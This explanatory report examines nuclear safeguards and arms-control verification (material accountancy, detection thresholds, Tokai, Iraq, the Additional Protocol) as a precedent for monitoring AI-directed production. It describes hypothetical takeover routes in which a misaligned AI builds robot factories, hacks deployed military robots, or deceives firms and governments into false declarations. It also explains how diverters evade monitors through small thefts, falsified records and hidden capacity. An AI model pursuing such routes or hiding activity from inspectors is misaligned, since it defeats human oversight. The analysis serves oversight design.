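# Arms-control verification as a precedent for monitoring AI-directed production

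## What is verification, and why consider it for AI-directed production?

Some researchers on AI risk worry about "misaligned" AI systems, whose aims differ from those of their operators. Such a system might gain power by having factories, robots and weapons built. Building them takes land, metal, electricity and months of work, so people outside the plant may see it early. Governments have decades of practice at watching one another for this kind of preparation. They call this verification, which means checking, by agreed or independent means, whether a party does what it has promised or declared.

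The worry is a hypothesis about future systems. No AI system has built itself an industrial base, and humans still ultimately directed production when Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025. The note argues that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, though Forethought calls it rough work and admits to limited confidence in its methods. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds much of the discussion superficial, partly because it overlooks how hard it is to develop and build new weapons. Slow, difficult construction makes the threat less likely and also gives anyone who is watching more time.

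Sources also disagree about whether people would notice the construction. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robotic infrastructure and attack it before the AI could finish it. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that an AI system could take control of existing industrial machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories. People might see this growth and mistake it for ordinary business. Some routes to power require no construction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one in which AI systems hack military robots that a state has already deployed. Monitoring production would not detect this, so verification of production can address only the risks that depend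 on new machines.

### What AI-directed production means

In AI-directed production, AI systems plan and manage the making of goods, machines or weapons. Either people or robots can do the physical work, and an inspector's job would be different in each case.

Forethought imagines AI managing human workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones. The AI system would follow what each person does, give specific advice in real time, redesign the process across a whole factory, and coordinate scattered teams on one complicated project. This requires only better thinking by the AI, not advances in robotics, so Forethought expects it to come first. An inspector could at least talk to the workers, who handle the parts and can remember and count them. But each worker might know only one small task, while only the AI system has the plan that connects the tasks.

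Where AI runs robots, machines do the physical work, including making more robots. In Forethought's account, a whole set of factories reproduces itself collectively, rather than any single robot copying itself. Each factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought adds that the first autonomous robots may specialise in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable use. This complicates verification because the early stage of a military buildup could consist of robot joints and machine tools, with no weapons on the site and hardly anyone there to question.

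Forethought expects the shift to robots to be gradual, so plants would probably use both human workers and robots. An agreement that covered only robot-run factories would lead to disputes over how many human employees exempt a plant, which is a good reason to base coverage on who directs the work.

### The parts of a verification system

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. For example, if two states agreed that neither would hold more than 10,000 armed robots, verification would mean gathering information about how many each state holds and judging whether either has exceeded the limit.

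Verification compares conduct with a promise, so it requires an agreement first. The agreement may set a ceiling, impose a ban, or only require reporting. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept checks on all the relevant nuclear material in their peaceful activities, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary. A state that never joins a treaty has made no promise, and UNIDIR points out that no verification system can legally check its compliance.

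Next, each state makes a declaration of what it holds, where, and for what purpose. The first declaration sets a baseline, and later ones have to be consistent with it. In UNIDIR's example, a treaty starts from 35,000 troops and requires a cut of 10 per cent a year, so the next year's figure should be 31,500. In the robot treaty, suppose one state declares 8,000 armed robots at six depots.

Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true. They visit the six depots and count 8,000 robots. They must also check that the declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If a seventh depot holds another 5,000 robots, every line of the declaration is still accurate, but the state is 3,000 robots over the limit.

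Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. To check correctness, inspectors work through a list that the state has given them, but to check completeness they have to search, in principle across a whole country, for something that may not exist. The IAEA (2013) told its governing board that it has the right and the obligation to check both, and it separates the two in its yearly findings. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others, it drew that conclusion only for the material they had declared.

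In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the track records of nuclear verification and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

Information for both checks comes from two main kinds of source. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check another state without that state's help. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility under agreed rules. Diplomats usually call the first kind "non-intrusive". *Verification* (1985), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats that label with some scorn and compares the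 watched state to a householder whose neighbours photograph the property from the air, monitor the telephone and question departing visitors without setting foot on the land. States tolerate such monitoring when they have agreed to it, and several American-Soviet treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

Every instrument also has its own blind spots and can be deceived in its own ways. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, a chapter of the same study, lists camouflage and the falsification of records among the methods of deception. Camouflage can fool a satellite camera and false records can fool an auditor, so designers of verification systems like to have several sources that a cheat would need to fool at once.

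Once information has been collected, someone has to judge what it means. SIPRI divides this work into processing the data, analysing them, identifying a possible violation and evaluating how much it matters. Identification often produces a probability. SIPRI gives the example of SALT II, a 1979 American-Soviet treaty that limited changes to the payload capacity of existing missiles to 5 per cent. Sensors might be able to establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Evaluation is even more political, and officials who agree on the evidence can still disagree sharply about what it shows.

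Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes, makes the judgement harder. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast the nerve agent sarin, which they say has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who finds sarin can be almost sure that it has a military purpose, but finding AI chips, or a plant that makes electric motors or robot arms, is little evidence of one.

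A system that monitors dual-use industry will produce false alarms, which are events that look like violations but have innocent causes. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 factories, five secretly make forbidden weapons. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other factories, it will raise about 105 alarms, of which about 100 will be false. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real violations, a trade-off that SIPRI regards as unavoidable.

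Inspectors also cannot rely on asking what the factory's managers intend, especially when the manager is an AI system. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. Cameras cannot record an AI system's reasons for choosing a plan. Multilateral verification has usually dealt with this problem by checking capabilities rather than intentions. UNIDIR notes, for example, that the IAEA spends enormous resources on checking states that are very unlikely to cheat.

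The last part is the response to a violation. A government that finds one may keep quiet to protect its sources, ask for an explanation, accuse the other side in public, retaliate or leave the treaty. SIPRI places the response outside verification proper, but verification is of little use without it. UNIDIR judges a verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act. Perfect detection is unachievable, and this test doesn't require it, because a fair chance of exposure deters many would-be cheats.

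### Safeguards inside states, arms control between them

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, both from the nuclear-weapons field, distinguish two traditions that AI writers often treat as one under the name "nuclear verification."

One form of verification is the IAEA's nonproliferation work, called "intra-state" verification, which checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian. Its core purpose is to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. Another is arms-control verification, called "inter-state", in which states that have agreed to limit their arms check whether the other side is complying. Its methods have ranged from very intrusive inspection to purely remote sensing. Baker counts a third family, the bans on nuclear tests, which distant sensors monitor and which has no obvious counterpart in a factory.

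The three regimes that matter most for comparison with AI-directed production sit on different sides of this line:

- The IAEA, founded in 1957, watches mainly the states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, to make sure that material from their reactors and fuel plants does not go into bombs. It runs about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count.
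- Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, states in Europe and North America, Russia among them, flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The purpose was reassurance about military forces and preparations, and any member could obtain the pictures, including members with no satellites of their own.
- New START, in force from 2011, had the United States and Russia watch each other to confirm that neither exceeded agreed limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Each side reported the numbers, types and locations of its weapons, and the other checked the reports with satellites and inspections.

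Who does the checking depends fairly closely on how many states take part. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in about 47 per cent of cases, and those institutions relied on remote monitoring, such as continuously running cameras, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The analysis was done in a two-day research sprint and the numbers are small, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact ratios.

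Each tradition suits a different AI problem. If two rival governments both use AI to produce armed robots and want to cap the numbers, the closer model is New START, with its declared totals, satellite monitoring and mutual inspections. If people worry that an AI system running a civilian factory will divert parts or machine time to something its owners never ordered, the closer model is the IAEA's, with outside inspectors and a running comparison of what goes into the plant and what comes out.

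The second match is imperfect because IAEA safeguards treat the state as the possible cheat, whereas a misaligned AI system might deceive both the government and the company into signing a false declaration in good faith. Unlike a cheating state, they would then have a reason to want the inspectors to succeed. But deterrence becomes doubtful. UNIDIR observes that verification can do little to deter a party that does not care about getting caught, which is why early detection of preparations matters. A misaligned system would have no reputation among states to protect, and might care about exposure only to the extent that people could still switch it off.

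Current proposals for AI verification seldom cover factories. Panda and McKeon note that AI writers usually apply the IAEA model to computing power. They expect politics to remain a bigger obstacle than technology. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic about some kinds of agreement but sees severe political challenges in the detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons. Baker confines his lessons to the specialised chips that train large AI models. He also notes that nuclear material was relatively easy to inspect because uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation. Steel, motors and batteries are neither rare nor radioactive.

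## How does the IAEA account for nuclear material, and how large a loss can it miss?

Radioactivity helps inspectors find nuclear material. To keep track of it, they rely on a plant's ability to weigh its uranium and plutonium and record the results. Material accountancy means checking that measured stocks match the records of what came in and went out. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes this as the fundamental safeguards measure, complemented by seals and cameras.

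The handbook compares accountancy with financial bookkeeping and stock control, though it says the differences are vast. A shopkeeper adds deliveries to the opening stock, subtracts sales, and compares the result with a count of the shelves, which can be exact. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, has to estimate its stock because much of it is liquid in tanks and pipes. The error in those estimates determines how much plutonium could go missing before anyone could be confident of a loss.

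### Keeping the books

A plant keeps separate books for each "material balance area", such as a store or a processing line. Staff must be able to determine how much material enters or leaves the area in each transfer and how much is inside when they take stock. The IAEA chooses each area's boundaries using design information from the state. If the state asks, the agency can draw a special boundary around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can account for what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

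Staff measure nuclear material at "key measurement points", the places where it is in a form that they can measure. These include inputs, outputs and stores. At a tank of dissolved fuel, for example, they might measure the volume of liquid, send a sample to a laboratory to find the plutonium concentration, and multiply the two. They record the result for each batch in grams.

The plant keeps two sets of records. The accounting records list how much nuclear material it has, where the material is, and every change to either. The operating records describe how the plant ran. At a reactor, for instance, they include the heat produced over a period, from which inspectors can calculate roughly how much plutonium the fuel should contain. Inspectors check the two sets against each other, so anyone who alters the accounting records to hide plutonium must also falsify the operating records to match.

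The state then sends the IAEA the changes in each area's stock, a list of the stock found at each stocktaking, and a balance that connects them. Codes in the reports distinguish an import from a shipment, a discard or a loss through radioactive decay. They also show whether the plant measured a batch itself or copied the figure from an earlier label. The agency matches shipments reported from one area or country with receipts reported from another, which makes it harder for material to disappear from the records between two plants.

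Finally, the operator takes a physical inventory, typically once a year. Staff measure or estimate every batch in the area, and inspectors come during the inventory or soon afterwards.

### Checking the books

Inspectors first calculate from the records how much material should be there. They compare this figure with the operator's list, then check the list against the material in the plant. They count items, weigh containers, determine volumes, take samples for chemical analysis, and use radiation detectors to measure material without opening its container.

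IAEA inspectors don't test everything. The agency decides how intensively to carry out each activity. In an example from its glossary, inspectors count all the items of fresh fuel but test only enough of them for a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. Inspectors also check the operator's instruments by watching staff calibrate them, asking the plant to measure standards whose true values the agency knows, and independently analysing some of the plant's samples.

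These independent measurements matter because an operator can divert material in two ways. The operator can keep honest records and take an amount small enough to pass for measurement error, or falsify the records, for example by exaggerating how much plutonium went into waste. Falsified records still balance, so the evidence is a gap between what the operator declared and what the inspector measured.

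A state could also hide missing material physically, by replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspecting both plants at the same time would expose the borrowing, but only if the inspectors know about both.

### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the stock that the books predict and the stock that staff measure:

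MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. According to the records, the closing stock should be 120 kg. If staff measure 118 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one is an apparent gain. Shipments here include every recorded decrease, such as waste and radioactive decay.

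How worrying is 2 kg? That depends on the kind of plant. Where material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and anything else means that somebody has made a mistake or something is missing. Where material comes in bulk, as powder or liquid, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF even from an honest operator. (Robots and chips are items too, which would make the counting easier, if not the rest of the job.)

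Measurement error has a random part and a systematic part. Random errors push some results up and others down, so they partly cancel over many measurements, but a systematic error pushes every result the same way. If a scale reads 0.2 per cent low, the total will be about 0.2 per cent low however many drums are weighed on it.

The IAEA publishes the uncertainty that it expects when different kinds of plant close their balances. The figures are standard deviations, relative to the amount of material, and they come from operating experience in the 1970s:

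| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

An error of one per cent is small for measurements of a hot, corrosive, intensely radioactive liquid, but whether they are accurate enough to detect a significant loss depends on how much plutonium a bomb needs.

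### A worked example

The IAEA measures nuclear material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These amounts differ from critical masses because they allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture.

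For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent uncertainty gives the yearly MUF a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody steals anything, the MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when no material is taken, and errors are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg has an even chance of raising the alarm. For a 95 per cent chance, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 3.3 standard errors in total. At 80 kg per standard error, that is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

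The same calculation gives the chance of an alarm for smaller thefts:

| Plutonium taken over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The most troubling result is in the second row, where taking enough plutonium for a bomb raises the chance of an alarm by about one percentage point compared with taking nothing.

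The example assumes one balance a year, an error of 1 per cent of throughput, no net bias, and a correct estimate of the error. It also assumes that the operator keeps honest records and that inspectors have no evidence except the balance. The last assumption understates what real safeguards can detect, but several of the others overstate it. For instance, an unnoticed bias could hide part of a theft or suggest a theft that never happened.

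Losses are harder to detect at larger plants because measurement error grows with throughput, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a plant one-tenth as large, with the same percentage error, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 26 kg or more. To detect a loss of 8 kg at the large plant, they would need to reduce the measurement uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent, roughly one thirty-third of the expected value.

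Better measurement also cannot reveal material that is never recorded. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller on how this could happen at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. At the time, the IAEA could not verify a plant's stated capacity, so an operator could understate it, wait for the inspectors to finish their monthly visit, and run undeclared uranium through the spare machines. Neither the feed nor the product would appear in the records, so the official figures would still balance.

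### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Japan has had large discrepancies at two plants in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. Neither turned out to be evidence of a weapons programme, and they had different causes.

The first was at a plant that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside its process equipment. Fine powder had settled on surfaces in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The industry calls such material "hold-up". The operator and the IAEA knew it was there but could measure it only roughly through the walls of the equipment, so a theft could have gone unnoticed. The operator stopped production, cleaned and replaced equipment, and recovered most of the powder. By late 1996 the hold-up was down to around 10 kg.

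The second was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japanese officials announced a shortfall of 206 kg, about 3 per cent of the roughly 6,900 kg of plutonium the plant had handled since it started work in 1977. Much of the discrepancy came from the starting figure, because reactor operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel from how the reactor ran rather than measuring it directly. The reprocessing plant can measure it only after dissolving the fuel. The IAEA calls the gap between the two figures a shipper/receiver difference.

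A few months later the officials reduced the shortfall to 59 kg, attributing the rest to plutonium in highly radioactive liquid waste, plutonium left on pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and radioactive decay. The 59 kg was less than 1 per cent of the total, within the range expected from measurement error, but it was also more than seven significant quantities. In 2004 the IAEA nonetheless concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, a judgement based on much more than the plant's balance.

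If inspectors miss a measurement, they may not be able to make it later. At the fuel plant, people could open the equipment and recover the missing material, but at the reprocessing plant they mostly had to reinterpret old figures, because no later inspection could measure fuel that had dissolved twenty years earlier.

### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

This is one reason the IAEA also uses containment and surveillance. Containment uses physical barriers, such as walls, containers and tamper-indicating seals. Surveillance uses cameras and other instruments to record what happens between inspectors' visits. Both help inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement of the plutonium, although neither measures it again. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where safeguarded items are.

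A seal on a container only needs to show whether someone has opened the container since an inspector last measured the contents, so it doesn't have to be strong. The inspector can accept the earlier measurement if the seal is intact, but has to measure again if it is broken.

Some nuclear reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can count the fuel in the core while they are running. The IAEA therefore allows inspectors to leave the core under seal during the yearly check of everything else, and to verify the core fuel when the operator next opens the reactor. Unattended instruments can also count bundles of spent fuel as they leave a reactor or monitor the reactor's power. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, verified more than 24,000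 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

Seals are less useful in a reprocessing plant because the material has to keep moving, but inspectors can still use cameras and radiation monitors to watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. A thief who removes too little to disturb the yearly balance may still have to carry it past a detector or install a pipe that does not match the declared design. The 264 kg figure is therefore a limit of the yearly balance, not of safeguards as a whole. The extra assurance is hard to quantify, though, because it depends on whether inspectors have anticipated the route a thief would use.

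More frequent balances also help. In "near real time accountancy", the operator keeps detailed data on stocks and transfers and makes the data available to the IAEA almost immediately, so inspectors can close a balance more often than once a year.

Suppose the plant in the example did this every month, again with a 1 per cent error. It would handle about 667 kg of plutonium in a month, with a standard error of 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg within that month. That is far less than 264 kg in a year, but still nearly three significant quantities. The 22 kg figure is also optimistic, because each balance depends on knowing how much material is inside the equipment at that moment, and the error in that amount doesn't shrink when the period gets shorter. Where nobody can measure the material in the equipment, the IAEA accepts a documented estimate with its own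 uncertainty.

A thief who took 8 kg every month would have 96 kg after a year without causing a large loss in any one month. Inspectors look for slow thefts like this by adding up the monthly results. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the yearly total is about 23 kg, so a 96 kg loss would stand out. If the same bias affects every month, the errors add up to 80 kg, and monthly balances detect the loss no better than a single yearly balance would. Frequent balances are therefore best at catching sudden thefts, and their value against slow ones depends on how much of the error is random.

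### How quickly must inspectors notice?

The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which are targets for how quickly it should be able to detect a diversion. They are based on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. Conversion time is short for plutonium metal, which is nearly ready for use. It is longer for spent fuel, which must first be reprocessed, and for low enriched uranium (less than 20 per cent uranium-235), which must be enriched further.

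| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, unused mixed fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

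The agency's current glossary, from 2022, gives the quantities and conversion times. The goals are in the 2001 edition, and Cochran quotes them in full. The 2022 edition no longer lists them among its safeguards concepts, and it defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a bomb. However, the agency still uses the goals. According to the IAEA (2025), it wrote to Iran on 30 July 2025 to remind it that the agency's goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

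The change in the glossary fits a wider shift in how the agency plans its work. Its older criteria prescribed similar checks for similar plants in every country. It now writes an approach for each state, based on how that state could acquire material for a bomb. It also sets a target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. Even the 2001 rules allowed longer target times for detection in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

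### Are the goals too slow?

Cochran, a physicist who worked on nuclear weapons at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the agency's goals don't follow from its own reasoning. If a state can make bomb components from metal in 7 to 10 days, it could finish before anyone notices under a one-month detection goal.

He checks the shorter estimate against the work of the Los Alamos laboratory in July 1945, when, by his reconstruction, it made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state that had prepared everything else could presumably work as fast today. He thinks the upper estimate of three weeks for plutonium compounds is too long, since a small laboratory could turn a few significant quantities into metal in a few days.

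Cochran makes a similar objection to the three-month goal for spent fuel. A state that already runs a declared reprocessing plant can take separated plutonium from the plant instead. Cochran puts the unexplained differences at such plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput, and argues that a state with a large plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The worked example supports him for a single theft, which would have a 6 per cent chance of setting off an alarm on the yearly balance. But a state that took the same amount every month would remove 96 kg over the year, which would set off the alarm about one time in three.

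Cochran also thinks the significant quantities are too large. His organisation estimated that a skilled bomb-maker could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg of plutonium, and proposed cutting the IAEA's values for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably notice in the worked example would still be 264 kg, but that would equal about 264 significant quantities instead of 33.

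The agency's definitions provide some defence. Its conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Few states could do all this without leaving signs that other governments could notice. The conversion times also exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Cochran himself reports that the experts who proposed the numerical goals in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, so the IAEA was never promising to catch every diversion before the bomb was ready.

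The risk of exposure may still deter a state, but only if inspectors visit often enough. Cochran says inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

One-month goals are therefore hard to defend as a guarantee of warning before a prepared state has bomb components, but weekly visits would not fully solve the problem. Cochran argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state, and that in that time the IAEA's staff would struggle to prepare a report and its board would struggle to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If he is right, faster inspection is of limited use for material that could be made into a bomb within days, and the more important question is whether a state should hold such material at all.

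### The workload in 2025

The agency's resources also limit how closely it can inspect. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language account of the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. The work covered 190 states, although Xinhua gives 191. The agency reached conclusions for 179 of the 190. It could not do so for the other 11 because an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material restricted its checks too much.

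The number of sites is rising faster than the number of checks. In 2024 the agency made slightly more checks at fewer sites. When the IAEA published that year's figures, Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, said that the amount of material under safeguards was still increasing and that the workload would grow as more countries turned to nuclear power. In 2023 inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about eleven days for each of that year's roughly 1,300 sites, though large plutonium plants need far more attention than small stores.

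Even accurate records are of little use if inspectors cannot reach the material. In a statement to the IAEA's board, Australia noted that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the stockpile of highly enriched uranium (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

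## How do inspectors look for sites that nobody has declared?

Iran had at least told the agency about the facilities that inspectors can no longer reach. Accountancy does not help with undeclared facilities, which a state should have reported to inspectors but did not.

Uranium that a state mines and enriches in secret never enters a declared plant's books. Inspectors with perfect instruments could therefore calculate zero material unaccounted for (MUF) at the declared plant while a secret plant made material for bombs.

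Good accounts of declared uranium make a secret program more expensive. A secret enrichment plant that took its uranium from a declared store would leave a gap in the store's accounts. To avoid this, the state has to hide a chain of mines, chemical plants and enrichment halls, which takes more money and people and gives outsiders more to find. Iraq built much of such a chain in the 1980s, but outsiders missed most of it.

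### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, mainly to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

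Some of that work was at Tuwaitha itself. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes many buildings there that housed research on two ways of enriching uranium. One was electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so collectors can catch it separately. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned the method as wasteful, so few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

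The main production plant was at Tarmiya, about 50 km north of Baghdad. Iraq designed it for 90 separators but had only eight running before the 1991 war. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the whole effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. They put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. Governments with spies and satellites had also underestimated the program. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes an assessment that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years sooner than analysts had believed before the 1991 war.

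Iraq hid a programme with 27,000 staff, which suggests that even a large industrial effort can go undetected.

After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspectors with far wider powers, who also monitored its industry for years. It kept hiding things from them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq stripped the separation equipment out of Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and refused inspectors access to the places where it had moved the equipment. In June 1991, inspectors found some of it at Falluja and photographed it leaving on trucks. Iraq gave a fuller account on 7 July but still denied that its Al Atheer site was for developing and making nuclear weapons.

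By 1995, inspectors had been searching Iraq for four years with extraordinary legal powers. That year Hussein Kamal, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected, and inspectors then recovered about 1.5 million pages of documents from a chicken farm. The Independent's *Saddam's arsenal* reports that his revelations showed Iraq had still managed to hide much of its nuclear programme from the IAEA.

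### What changed in 1997

The agency's main response was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a template for a supplementary agreement that each state signs separately with the IAEA. Besides nuclear material, a state that accepts it has to declare every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. It also has to declare factories that make specialised equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment. Inspectors can therefore ask about the machines before any uranium goes into them.

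Inspectors can also visit at short notice, which the protocol calls "complementary access". The usual notice is 24 hours, but inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there within two hours. The host may use managed access, meaning inspection under rules that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

The IAEA later claimed that with such authority in 1991, inspectors would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because inspectors already at the site could have walked across it and asked to see the next building. The claim is much less plausible for Tarmiya. Under the protocol, inspectors need a specific question about an undeclared place before they can visit it, and they must normally give the state a chance to answer first.

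The agency also asked for earlier notice of new plants. The original rule normally required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A state could therefore legally finish most of an enrichment plant before declaring it. The revised rule, "modified Code 3.1", requires the information as soon as the state decides to build.

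The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but the IAEA gives its broadest assurance, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only to states that have brought the protocol into force.

### What a cotton cloth can pick up

Inspectors also began to take environmental samples. In the most common method, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square over a wall, pipe or ventilation duct, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory.

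Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect dust. Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and a little of it always escapes. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid specks, many of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A speck that size holds roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a speck with 60 per cent must have come from enrichment.

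Cleaning rarely removes all of this dust, because there are so many specks and they settle in cracks, ducts and clothing. A gram of uranium would make about 200 billion specks of this size. If a cleaning crew removed 99.99 per cent of them, 20 million would remain, and the laboratory needs only a few.

Specks of uranium can also remain at a site after its buildings are demolished. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, records that inspectors sampled a suspect location in Iran after an access agreement in August 2020 and planned to visit a second the following month. Laboratories later found processed uranium in samples from both, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at one of them around 2004.

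A sample shows that enriched uranium touched a surface, but the specks may have arrived on second-hand equipment, and it is hard to tell when they got there. Inspectors also have to know which building to swipe and get inside it, so environmental sampling is better for testing a suspicion than for raising one. The method also suits uranium unusually well. Metal dust would not identify a plant that made robots, because any machine shop leaves metal dust too.

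### Finding somewhere to look

To find undeclared sites, inspectors need leads from outside a state's own declarations. Commercial satellite pictures can show new construction, fresh digging or traffic at a site that is supposed to be idle. Trade data can reveal a purchase with no declared use. For example, if one state reports selling centrifuge parts to another that has declared no centrifuge plant, inspectors can ask the buyer what the parts are for.

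Governments also pass on intelligence, which the agency has used much more freely since Iraq. It has to check this intelligence, because a government may be mistaken or have its own reasons for accusing a rival. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

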